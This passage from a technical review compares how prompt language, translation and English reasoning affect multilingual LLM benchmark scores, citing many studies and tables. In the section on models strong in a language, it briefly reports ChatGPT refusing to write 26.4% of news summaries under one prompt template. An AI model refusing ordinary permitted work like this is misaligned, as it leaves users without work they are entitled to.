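Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, divided the prompt into four parts: the instruction, the text to work on, the worked examples and the output. Each could be in English or in the original language, which gives 16 combinations, plus eight more for prompts without examples. They tested 35 languages on four tasks, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used Google Translate for every translation.

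Their main result is that the best combination beat a fully translated prompt in 92% of languages and a fully native one in 90%. This overstates the benefit, because the best of 24 combinations will usually beat any single one partly by luck. Their analysis of all 24 combinations is more useful, since it relates the language of each part of the prompt to the score without first selecting the best combination.

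The text worked better in its original language for question answering, where the model had to find the answer in a passage, and for named entity recognition, where it had to list the people, places and organisations that a text mentions. The correlation between keeping the original text and scoring well averaged 0.33 for question answering and 0.32 for named entity recognition, and it was stronger in low-resource languages. For summarisation and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged only 0.05.

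Part of this preference may come from the scoring. When a model answered in English, Mondshine and colleagues had to translate the answer back to compare it with the reference, so a correct name could lose marks because its spelling had changed. Question-answering accuracy also correlated more strongly with translation quality when the whole prompt was translated (0.23) than with the best partial translation (0.05).

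The language of the instruction usually made little difference, though English had a slight advantage. Summarisation was the exception, with English instructions correlated with better scores in Uzbek (0.42), Persian (0.37) and Japanese (0.33). In low-resource languages, GPT-3.5 also produced better summaries when it wrote them in English and Google Translate translated them. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral also did better with original text on the first two tasks, but showed no clear pattern for summaries.

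*DeepSEA* found a similar benefit when the model did its own translation. In its summarisation task, the model reads an English article and writes a one-sentence summary in a Southeast Asian language. Writing the summary in English and then translating it raised SEA-LION v4's score by 4.4 points in low-resource languages and 1.0 in high-resource ones. The score is chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters on a scale of 0 to 100. The model didn't have to read the weaker language, so the gain must come from how it planned or wrote the summary.

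Translating the text itself can raise one model's score and lower another's. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) used Google Translate to translate Arabic posts into English but kept the instructions in Arabic. Llama 3 70B and Phi-3.5 did better on the translated posts. GPT-4o mini, Mistral NeMo and the Arabic model Jais did better on the originals, and Aya 32B hardly changed. Each score comes from the best-scoring prompt for that condition, so small differences mean little.

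### Programming tasks

Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* that English prompts do not always give the best results for programming tasks. They translated the descriptions of 230 Python and 230 Java tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, and native speakers corrected the translations. The general instructions and the first line of each function, which names its inputs, stayed in English.

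The table shows how often the code passed its tests, in percent:

| Model and programming language | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Python | 23.4 | 30.0 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 26.9 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python | 25.1 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Java | 32.8 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
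| DeepSeek-V3, Java | 26.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Java | 37.1 | 32.3 | 17.9 | 35.0 | 37.3 |

Chinese descriptions gave the best Python results for all three models, but that advantage disappeared in Java. The largest change was Claude's drop in Java with Hindi descriptions, where 34% of its programs compiled, compared with 49% with English descriptions. On another 100 tasks that required whole Python classes, Claude did best with English descriptions, and the other two models showed no statistically clear differences between languages.

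These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because Afrin and colleagues ran each of the 460 tasks ten times on settings meant to minimise randomness and counted the runs as separate results. GPT-4o mini's gain with Chinese is about 15 tasks out of 230. The experiment does show that a question in English isn't always the easiest version for a model. It doesn't measure a recoverable gap, because it changed the language of the question rather than the instructions, and the models were told to write only code.

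The source of a problem may also affect which prompt language works best. In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. The models usually did best in the languages that each problem's source officially supports. On 756 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, translation into English raised the accuracy of open models by a median of 3.2% but lowered that of closed models by 5.3%.

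Translation worked better on the other two sets of problems. AtCoder's problems are more than twice as long as those from LeetCode, another contest site, and 74% of them include a story, compared with 21% on LeetCode. A translation is more likely to lose a detail when the story is long. The closed models may also have handled the Japanese well enough to gain little from translation.

### Which models, tasks and languages gain

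Low-resource languages might seem certain to gain most from English reasoning, and in several experiments they do. Swahili rose by 9.2 points for PaLM and by 15.2 for s1. But the scores from Takase and Honda show no such pattern. Averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, English reasoning changed the scores as follows:

| Question language | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
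| French | +7.2 |
| Russian | +5.4 |
| Thai | +4.2 |
| Japanese | +4.0 |
| German | +3.1 |
| Bengali | +2.1 |
| Telugu | +1.3 |
| Chinese | +1.2 |
| Swahili | +0.1 |
| Spanish | −0.6 |

The gain from reasoning in English most likely depends on the difference between how well a model reads a language and how well it reasons in it. A model that can barely read Telugu gains little because it still can't interpret the question. A model that reads and reasons well in Spanish also gains little. The gain should be largest where a model reads a language fairly well but makes mistakes when writing several steps of reasoning in it.

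The French results are hard to explain in this way because all four models scored lower with native reasoning in French than in German or Spanish, although French is one of the best-resourced languages. A fault in the French examples or in how the scoring program reads French answers could have lowered those scores.

The same explanation would account for the mixed results on model size. Self-translation did little for the smallest XGLM models, which were poor translators, and more for larger ones. Among more capable models, the gain was smaller. Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.5 points on average from English reasoning, the three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters gained 1.7 to 2.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost nothing on school mathematics. These models come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

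Reasoning in English helps most clearly on tasks that need several written steps, such as mathematics and science, in open models that are still weak in the task's language. Summaries in low-resource languages tend to improve when the model drafts them in English. When a model has to copy an answer from a passage, it is usually better to leave the passage in its original language. For classification and programming, the best language varies so much between models and prompts that no general correction would be safe. Models can do better on questions about local culture in the local language.

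## Experiments that locate where the points are lost

For most models, reasoning in English recovers only part of the shortfall. The rest could arise because the model misreads the question, reasons badly about a question it has read correctly, or makes a mistake in writing out the answer. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tried to separate these causes by repairing one stage at a time and measuring how much the score rose.

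One of their examples is a Korean problem that asks how much shorter a candle gets between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. if it melts by 2 centimetres every hour. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model they tested, misread the candle as a matchstick and the hour as a minute. Its arithmetic was correct for that misreading. It converted four hours to 240 minutes and multiplied by 2 to get 480 centimetres, but the right answer is 8.

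### Repairing one stage at a time

The main experiments used four sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. These models reason mostly in English whatever language the question is in, then often answer in the language of the question. Asking them to reason in English would therefore change little, and almost all of the points they lose in other languages would still be lost.

To repair the understanding stage, Kang and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's chain of thought. It began "Okay, let's see. I understand the question as", followed by the benchmark's own English version of the question. The original question stayed in the prompt, and the model continued reasoning from this opening. To repair the answer stage, they took the answer from the model's chain of thought instead of its final response. They could not directly repair the reasoning stage, so they attributed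 to it any lost points that the other two repairs did not explain.

The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen3 4B on PolyMath-Low, a set of 125 school mathematics problems taken from MGSM. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Question language | No repair | Answer taken from the reasoning | English version supplied | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
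| German | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 85.1 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 70.9 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| Average of ten languages | 81.1 | 81.1 | 91.9 | 92.2 |

Supplying the English version of each problem tripled the Swahili score and raised the average by 10.8 points. Taking the answer from the reasoning left the average unchanged. For the English problems, the inserted text only repeats the question, and the score fell slightly, so repetition alone can't explain the Swahili gain.

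### Dividing up the shortfall

The effect of one repair can depend on the other. Taking the answer from the chain of thought won't help much if the model has been solving the wrong problem. Kang and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. For each repair, it averages the gain when that repair comes first and the gain when it comes after the other.

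For a given language, let S₀ be the score with no repair, S_U the score with the English version supplied, S_T the score with the answer taken from the reasoning, and S_UT the score with both repairs. The shortfall H is the model's best unrepaired score in any language minus S₀. Then:

- understanding: φ_U = ½ [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]
- answer: φ_T = ½ [(S_T − S₀) + (S_UT − S_U)]
- reasoning: φ_R = H − φ_U − φ_T

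If φ_U or φ_T comes out negative, it counts as zero. For Swahili, the best score is the 96.5% in English, so H = 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points, and:

- φ_U = ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55
- φ_T = ½ [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25
- φ_R = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Misunderstanding thus accounts for 87% of the Swahili shortfall. The same calculation gives a different picture for languages with more text:

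| Question language | Shortfall | Understanding | Answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 67.2 | 58.55 | 2.25 | 6.4 |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 18.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Japanese | 11.2 | 6.15 | 0 | 5.05 |
| German | 8.5 | 1.85 | 0 | 6.65 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that failures of understanding cause most of the gap. Their overall figure weights each language by the size of its shortfall, and Swahili and Telugu make up more than 60% of the total shortfall for this model. The conclusion is well supported for those two languages, but failures of understanding account for just over half of a much smaller shortfall in Japanese and about a fifth of the shortfall in German.

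The answer stage also mattered more in the smallest model. With Qwen3 1.7B in Swahili, taking the answer from the reasoning added 1.1 points on its own, but 11.8 points when the model also had the English version. With the English version, the model was solving more of the problems correctly but then failing to give the answer properly.

### Reasoning as a residual

Subtraction can't show that the last column of the table measures reasoning. Qwen3 4B had the same English text in its chain of thought for the German problems as for the English ones, and it reasoned mainly in English both times. Yet it scored 89.6% on the German problems and 95.2% on the English ones, and it is hard to see why its reasoning should have been worse on the German ones.

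Faulty test questions are a likely cause. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in MGSM's translations, including a German problem in which an orange costs "5 times less" than a watermelon instead of 5 less. PolyMath-Low probably inherited some of these errors. Supplying the correct English wouldn't always help, because the prompt still contained the faulty version and the model could follow it.

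Reasoning accounts for 8.8 of the 9.9 points that gpt-oss-20b loses in Japanese, according to the formula. On the full MGSM, Peter and colleagues found that the same model scored 10.8 points lower in Japanese than in English, but only 4.4 points lower after they corrected the questions and improved the program that reads the answers. Much of the apparent reasoning loss in Japanese may therefore come from faults in the test. In Swahili, the same corrections reduced the gap only from 22.0 to 18.4 points, so faulty questions can't explain most of it.

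Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, object that misunderstanding the question explains only part of the loss. They varied the question language and the reasoning language separately on PolyMath's medium-difficulty problems. Qwen3 4B scored 53.6% when both were English. It averaged 29.2% with questions in Swahili or Telugu and reasoning in English, and 2.0% with questions in English and reasoning in Swahili or Telugu. Changing the reasoning language lowered the score about twice as much as changing the question language.

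This limits the earlier finding but doesn't contradict it, because Kang and colleagues let their models reason in English. Under that condition, misreading is the main source of lost points in Swahili. When an evaluator forces a model of this size to reason in Swahili, the reasoning itself can collapse, as it did in several of the training experiments. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, since Kang and colleagues measured 74.7% for the same model on the English problems.

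Zhang and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning. They had one model write several English solutions to each problem and another turn each solution into a graph of intermediate results, with links showing which results depend on which. They then checked how many of these results a model correctly reached when reasoning in another language. If one step is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, a model that reaches 9 gets credit, one that stops at 16 − 3 has only attempted the step, and one that reaches 11 has made an error. In low-resource languages, models missed more of the required results and more of the links between them. In one Swahili example, the model skipped the price after a discount and calculated the tax on the original price.

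A chain of thought can also be faulty even when the final answer is right, and stage attribution misses this because it uses only accuracy. *Beg to Differ* (2025) checked whether models' reasoning agreed with their answers, and found about twice as many contradictions in languages with non-Latin scripts as in Latin-script languages.

Other work also supports the importance of understanding the question. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier study of Korean by Ko, Son and Choi that reached a similar conclusion for models without long reasoning. Lasbordes and colleagues, using models they had trained to reason in particular languages, found that understanding the question "remains a primary bottleneck". In their Swahili experiments, the language of the questions affected the score somewhat more than the language of the reasoning. However, the share of points lost at each stage depends on training,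 and Kwon and colleagues point out that studies like Kang and colleagues' examine only fully trained models.

### What a supplied translation can prove

Qwen3 4B's English score of 96.5% had already shown that it could do the mathematics. Adding an English version of the question to the prompt, while keeping the Swahili question and instructions, raised its score from 29.3% to 88.0%, recovering most of the lost points. On the problems it regained, the model had mostly failed to understand the Swahili. The low score therefore understated its mathematical ability but accurately reflected its weak Swahili.

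Comparing the four sizes of Qwen3 makes this clearer. These are their PolyMath-Low scores (%):

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili, English version supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 |

The English score hardly changes as the models grow from 4 to 14 billion parameters, while the Swahili score rises by 44 points. The models differ on this test mainly in how well they read Swahili, but someone who saw only the Swahili scores might conclude that the largest model was far better at school mathematics.

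Harder problems gave a similar result. On PolyMath-High, which consists mostly of competition problems, Qwen3 4B scored 28.8% in Swahili, 50.4% with the English version supplied and 53.9% on the English originals.

Kang and colleagues also tested translation separately. They had five models translate sentences from ten languages into English, and GPT-4.1 graded how much of the meaning each translation kept. The grades had a correlation of 0.951 with each model's PolyMath-Low score in a language divided by its score in its best language. This agrees with the repair experiment but is weaker evidence about cause. Larger models tend to be better at both tasks, and a few very low scores, such as the smallest model's 7.2% in Swahili, can raise a correlation.

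As with GPT-3 and Telugu, supplying a translation doesn't show that the model reads Swahili better than its score suggests, and the 58.7 points the translation adds don't count towards the recoverable gap. Reporting 88.0% as the model's Swahili score would mislead anyone whose users will type questions in Swahili without translation.

### Translating only the questions a model misreads

A company could put a translator in front of the model. Kang and colleagues looked for a way to avoid translating every question, and they call their method Selective Translation. They first needed to detect misunderstandings, so they counted a problem as misunderstood if the model got it wrong unaided but right when given the English version. This label is imperfect because the models' answers vary between runs, so some problems will switch from wrong to right by chance.

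The best detectors were trained on labelled examples. One was a small neural network that reads the model's internal vector at the end of its chain of thought. For Qwen3 4B on PolyMath-Low, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on misunderstood and understood problems) was 85.5%. Guessing from how often the model misunderstood each language gave 66.2%. Asking the model whether it had understood gave 61.6%, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on a model to report its own misreadings.

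When the detector signals a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English, and the model starts again with the translation in its chain of thought. Translating 19.3% of the questions this way raised the average PolyMath-Low score from 81.1% to 88.0%, while translating all of them raised it to 89.4%. The share of questions translated ranged from 3.7% for German to 86.4% for Swahili.

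Selective Translation helped less in other tests. On science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-ProX, it raised Qwen3 4B's average from 72.7% to 74.3%, while translating every question raised it to 76.5%. With gpt-oss-20b, the average rose by 0.9 points on PolyMath-Low and didn't improve on MMLU-ProX. Translation quality also limits the result. Even when GPT-4.1 translated every Telugu problem, Qwen3 4B scored 80.5%, compared with 87.7% on the benchmark's own English versions.

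*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) criticises the separate detector because it can add delay, and instead trains the model to call a translator when its own reasoning is unreliable. Kang and colleagues found that their detector took less than a hundredth of a second per question. Most of the extra time came from running the model again, which raised the average from 2.45 to 3.30 seconds per question on PolyMath-Low. With either method, the score measures the model and the translator together.

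### Changing only the language of a passage

A model can also misread a document that accompanies a question. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five recent models an article in one of 18 languages and asked questions about it. The questions, the models' answers and the reference answers were in English, so only the language of the article changed. The languages ranged from English and Portuguese to Fon (spoken in West Africa) and Ayacucho Quechua (spoken in Peru), but did not include Japanese.

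The main sample contained 150 articles and about 6,100 questions, and produced roughly 820,000 scored answers. All the articles came from the Jehovah's Witnesses' online library, which has human translations into many languages that other benchmarks omit. The main analysis used open-ended questions that require inference or interpretation. It scored answers by token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference:

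F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + r)

Here p is the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and r is the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer. A perfect match scores 1.

The average score was 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 lower (95% interval 0.072 to 0.084) with articles in the 16 languages other than English and Portuguese. This is a drop of about 17% in the score, but not necessarily in the number of questions answered correctly. All five models showed a gap, ranging from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest English score.

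Da Silva and Eicher used Portuguese as a baseline to separate the cost of leaving English from the further cost of using a language with less text:

net gap = (English score − other language's score) − (English score − Portuguese score)

The gap was 0.061 in Portuguese, a language with plenty of text. Subtracting this from the gaps in the other 16 languages left an average of 0.016 (0.013 to 0.020), so about four fifths of their average loss also occurred in Portuguese.

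Some of that loss may come from the scoring. A model reading the English article can copy its wording, which the reference answer is likely to share, while a model reading Portuguese has to translate and may choose a synonym. The raw gap was much larger for questions about literal details (0.242) than for questions about an article's purpose (0.044), as one would expect if copying helped. The net gap avoids this problem because it compares Portuguese with other languages that also require translation.

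Copying probably isn't the whole explanation, because Da Silva and Eicher report that measures of meaning also showed a gap. Human raters compared pairs of answers to the same question and preferred the one based on the language with more resources in 61.6% of 138 decisive judgments. This is modest support, since the raters agreed poorly when they graded answers individually. In a test on 40 articles, the gap grew from 0.118 to 0.146 when the models received only the relevant paragraphs, so trouble finding the right place in a long article can't explain it.

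Answers were slightly better with Swahili articles than with Portuguese ones, by 0.016. The smaller Qwen3 models' severe misreading of Swahili evidently doesn't occur in these newer models on this task. The largest net gaps were in Ayacucho Quechua (0.059), Aymara (0.048) and Fon (0.043).

For 36 of the questions, da Silva and Eicher also tested four of the models without any article. Adding the article raised the average score by 0.147 when it was in English, by 0.087 when it was in Portuguese and by 0.006 when it was in Fon. The sample is small, but the results suggest that these models got almost nothing from the Fon text.

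## Tasks in which the question's own language does better

English prompts work best in mathematics, where a problem means much the same in every language. They can lower scores on tasks that depend on the exact wording of a text or on what people in a particular country know. They can also lower the score of a model that already handles the question's language well.

### Models that are strong in the language

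In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tested two models that they regard as English-centric, ChatGPT (a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used six standard benchmarks covering 24 languages other than English. The table gives average scores, where a high-resource language is one that makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl.

| Condition | ChatGPT: high-resource | ChatGPT: low-resource | Llama 2: high-resource | Llama 2: low-resource |
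|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native instructions | 50.8 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 29.5 |
| English instructions | 56.4 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 35.2 |
| Native reasoning | 53.8 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 28.8 |
| English-pivot reasoning | 59.6 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
| Supplied translation (Google Translate) | 61.4 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 54.4 |

English helped both models on average, and a supplied translation helped most, especially in low-resource languages.

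Liu and colleagues then ran the Chinese versions of the same benchmarks on two models that are strong in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B and 01.AI's Yi 34B. In the columns for Chinese and English instructions, the question stayed in Chinese.

| Task | Qwen1.5: Chinese instructions | Qwen1.5: English instructions | Qwen1.5: supplied translation | Yi: Chinese instructions | Yi: English instructions | Yi: supplied translation |
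|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (MGSM) | 78.8 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 63.2 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 93.0 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Inference (XNLI) | 55.8 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 49.6 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS-X) | 71.8 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 43.6 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Short factual answers (MKQA) | 36.6 | 32.7 | 45.7 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 |
| News summaries (XL-Sum) | 41.3 | 39.7 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 35.1 | 36.3 |

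News summarization was the only task on which both models scored highest with Chinese instructions, but English instructions lowered their scores by less than 2 points. Qwen1.5 scored 10 points lower when Google Translate translated the article into English and the summary back into Chinese. Part of that drop may come from the scoring method, which counts the words a summary shares with a Chinese reference, because a translated summary will probably share fewer.

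Models that were stronger in Chinese mostly benefited less from English, but English seldom lowered their scores. In maths, the fairest comparison is between conditions where the model reasoned step by step. Switching from a Chinese question and Chinese reasoning to a supplied English translation and English reasoning raised Llama 2's score by 19.2 points, ChatGPT's by 8.8 and Yi's by 6.0. It lowered Qwen1.5's by 1.6 points, a difference of four problems.

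A poorly chosen English prompt can also lower scores for reasons that have little to do with language. Liu and colleagues tested a template that instructed the model to act as an expert, retell the request in English and answer it step by step. With this template, ChatGPT refused to write 26.4% of the news summaries, which happened with no other prompt. ChatGPT's summary score in high-resource languages was 22.8 with the template, compared with 32.5 with native-language instructions.

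To test cultural knowledge, Liu and colleagues used the language and social science questions from M3Exam, a set of multiple-choice questions from real school exams. One of these questions is about a Swahili proverb. Translation into English lowered the scores of Qwen1.5 and Yi on the Chinese questions, but it raised Llama 2's scores in every language and had mixed effects on ChatGPT's. In the version published in 2025, Liu and colleagues conclude that native prompts are more effective for culture-related tasks. The exam results support this conclusion only for models that are also strong in the language.

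### Details lost in translation

Saji and colleagues give an example of a translation error in English reasoning, using a Hindi version of MGSM. Mike had five pen pals but has lost touch with two of them. They each send him two five-page letters a week, he does the same in return, and he writes a page in six minutes. The task is to find how many hours a week he spends writing:

3 pen pals × 2 letters × 5 pages × 6 minutes = 180 minutes = 3 hours

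Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B reached this answer when it reasoned in Hindi. When it reasoned in English, it correctly worked out that three pen pals remained, but then wrote that Mike "sends 2 letters, each 5 pages long", as if he sent two letters in total, and answered two hours.

However, the Hindi sentence is ambiguous. Its word for "each" comes directly before the word for "week", so the sentence can also mean that they send two letters every week. This Hindi version is a machine translation that people then checked, so the fault may lie partly in the test.

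To estimate how common such errors are, Saji and colleagues collected the wrong answers that QwQ-32B gave when reasoning in English. They showed GPT-4o mini each question with QwQ-32B's reasoning, told it that the answer was wrong, and asked whether the reasoning had left out or mistranslated anything. On MGSM, the share of wrong answers with such an error ranged from 30% in high-resource languages to 77% in low-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it ranged from 33% to 44%.

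Native speakers labelled 150 of the same cases in Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 77% of them. The model's false positives and false negatives were roughly equal in number, so the overall shares may be about right for these languages even though many individual labels are wrong.

It is less clear whether native reasoning would have avoided these errors, though Saji and colleagues assume it would. GPT-4o mini wasn't given an attempt at the same question in the original language, and a model that misreads a Telugu sentence while reasoning in English may also misread it while reasoning in Telugu. English reasoning was also more accurate overall, and its lead was larger on GPQA than on MGSM. Translation errors are a common reason English reasoning fails, but they don't make native reasoning better in general.

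### Problems that only native reasoning solves

A better test is to have the same model reason about the same question in English and in another language. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *x1* with Qwen3 4B on MGSM. Depending on the language, the model solved roughly 3% to 9% of the problems (about 8 to 22 of 250) only when it reasoned in a language other than English. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since a second attempt in English would also solve some problems that the first one missed.

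Ye and colleagues then trained a family of models, also called x1, to choose a reasoning language for each question, with separate versions for maths and culture. For every training question, a model produced one solution in English and one in another language. They kept the solution with the better answer, dropped ties and fine-tuned the original model on the remaining solutions. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after this training, averaged over three runs.

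| Model | MGSM: before | MGSM: after | FORK: before | FORK: after | CulturalBench: before | CulturalBench: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 77.7 | 73.7 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.6 | 83.6 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.0 | 84.4 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 82.0 |

The gains in maths are small, and avoiding English can't explain all of them. The 4-billion-parameter model's largest gain, 3.5 points, was on the English originals, where using the question's own language means using English.

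FORK covers food customs, and CulturalBench has 1,696 questions about customs in 45 countries and regions. The questions in both are in English, so any benefit from reasoning in another language cannot come from avoiding translation. Ye and colleagues think that a model recalls cultural facts more accurately in the language associated with the culture. One question asks what people should avoid during the Ghost Festival in Chinese culture. Qwen3 32B reasoned in English and chose having a haircut, while its x1 version reasoned in Chinese and correctly chose swimming.

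They also had GPT-5 mini check whether the cultural facts each model recalled were decisive for the right answer. For the 14-billion-parameter models, 55% of those facts were decisive in x1 and 49% in the original.

Ye and colleagues argue that this advantage will persist in larger models. On questions where x1 switched language, its gains exceeded its losses by about the same amount at all three model sizes on the cultural tests, while the difference shrank with model size on MGSM. The overall scores are less convincing, since the largest model gained only 0.7 points on each cultural test. It also gained 1.7 points on CulturalBench when it answered without reasoning, so the training itself probably accounts for part of the improvement.

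### Questions written by native speakers

Most of the benchmarks in these comparisons are translations from English, so they contain few questions that depend on another country's customs. Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, in *MultiNRC*, had native speakers write 1,055 difficult questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. For the 580 questions about culture or about maths with local content, people also wrote English versions. The table shows how many points the average score of 14 models changed when they received the English version:

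| Original language | Cultural questions | Maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| French | −5.0 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +3.5 | +19.1 |
| Chinese | +1.4 | +12.5 |

All 14 models did worse on the English versions of the French cultural questions. But English helped greatly with the Spanish and Chinese maths questions, which also require local knowledge, such as traditional units of measurement.

English can even help with everyday knowledge from a French-speaking country. In one question, someone goes out with four green banknotes and a silver coin with a golden edge, and comes home with €200. The notes are worth €100 each and the coin €1, so the missing amount is 4 × 100 + 1 − 200 = €201. OpenAI's o3 mistook the coin for a €2 coin when asked in French, but identified it correctly when asked in English.

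The selection of questions favours the English versions. Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got the original wrong. Some of those failures will have been due to chance or the particular wording, so models should do somewhat better on almost any new version. The Spanish and Chinese gains are therefore probably overstated. The French loss on cultural questions is more convincing because it occurred despite this bias.

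The reference answers can differ as well. One question asks for the height in modern units of Guan Yu, a Chinese general said to have been nine *chi* tall. The Chinese reference answer is 217 centimetres, although it gives one *chi* as 23.1 to 23.3 centimetres, which would make him 208 to 210 centimetres tall. The English reference answer is 2.08 metres. A grader applying these references strictly would reject 208 centimetres in Chinese and accept it in English.

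Fabbri and colleagues also kept the original questions and asked the models to reason in English. This hardly changed the average over the 14 models, which went from 29.2% to 29.3%. The average fell to 28.0% when the models had to write out an English translation first. The best model, o3-pro, fell further, from 49.0% with native reasoning to 46.0% with English reasoning and 41.7% with its own translation.

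### Wording that has no English equivalent

The other 475 questions in MultiNRC have no English version because they depend on grammar or wordplay. In one, the model has to explain a French riddle in which a Norman and a Breton argue over who owns "mon chien Michel" (my dog Michel). The phrase sounds like Mont Saint-Michel, the island abbey near the border between Normandy and Brittany. An English translation would lose the pun that the model has to explain.

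A model can still reason in English about such a riddle if it has the French text. Averaged over the 14 models, reasoning in English changed wordplay scores by −1.2 to +1.7 points, depending on the language, and grammar and usage scores by −1.8 to +2.0. Translating the text would do more harm than reasoning about it in English.

The prompt's language also matters when the model has to write well in another language. In *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation*, Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 translate advertising and biomedical texts between Spanish and Italian, with instructions in either English or the target language. People who compared the translations in pairs tended to prefer those made with target-language instructions. The study used three prompt templates, but people judged translations only from the one whose output varied most,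 so the effect may be smaller with the other two.

### Emotional reactions that differ between cultures

Questions whose right answer depends on the reader's culture can test whether cultural content is enough to make native prompts better. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such questions in seven languages. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and asks which of 14 emotions a person in it would feel. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning in East Asia but may look festive to people elsewhere. At least five native speakers of each language labelled every situation, and the most common choice became the right answer for that language.

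Dai and colleagues then varied the prompt language separately from the language of the data for two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-VL 8B. English prompts generally did best, and matching the prompt language to the data did not reliably raise scores. On the Japanese questions with pictures, Gemma scored 44.1% with an English prompt, 39.3% with Arabic and 30.5% with Japanese. With about 400 questions, the gap of nearly 14 points between English and Japanese prompts is too large to be chance.

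One suggested explanation is that a matching prompt may bring out stereotypes associated with the language. A simpler possibility is that Gemma followed the Japanese instructions less well. Trying several wordings of those instructions would help distinguish these explanations. The situations also came from English versions, so their wording contains little that only a Japanese speaker would notice. They test how well a model predicts people's feelings, which may have little to do with recalling local facts.

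### What decides which language works better

The model's strength in the language seems to matter more than whether the topic is cultural. Liu and colleagues also tested real requests from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, up to 100 in each of ten languages, and had GPT-4o rate the answers. ChatGPT did better with the original requests in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and had mixed results in languages with less text. Llama 2 did better with translated requests in all ten languages.

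GPT-4o classified between 30% and 74% of the requests, depending on the language, as needing local cultural knowledge. Llama 2 still did better on these requests with translations in every language. If cultural content determined which version worked better, the originals should have produced better results in at least some of these comparisons. However, GPT-4o applied the label broadly, for example to a request to polish a dramatic dialogue in Chinese.

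A prompt in the question's own language cannot supply local facts that the model never learned. Saito and colleagues found that scores for knowledge of Japan tended to rise with the amount of computation used for training on Japanese text. When a model has learned a fact, it may recall that fact better in English or in the question's own language. The Ghost Festival question favoured Chinese and the euro question favoured English, so the topic alone is a poor guide to which language will work better.

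The effect of wording is easier to predict. When an answer depends on a pun or a point of grammar, translation removes what the question is testing, however good the model is. Translation harms an ordinary maths problem only if it loses a detail.

A scoring rule can also make prompting in the original language look better than it is. Word-overlap scoring penalises good summaries that have been translated, but multiple-choice exams do not have this problem. The points Qwen1.5 and Yi lost on translated Chinese exam questions are therefore better evidence for native prompts than the 10 points Qwen1.5 lost on summaries.

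## Audits of what the benchmarks and their scoring measure

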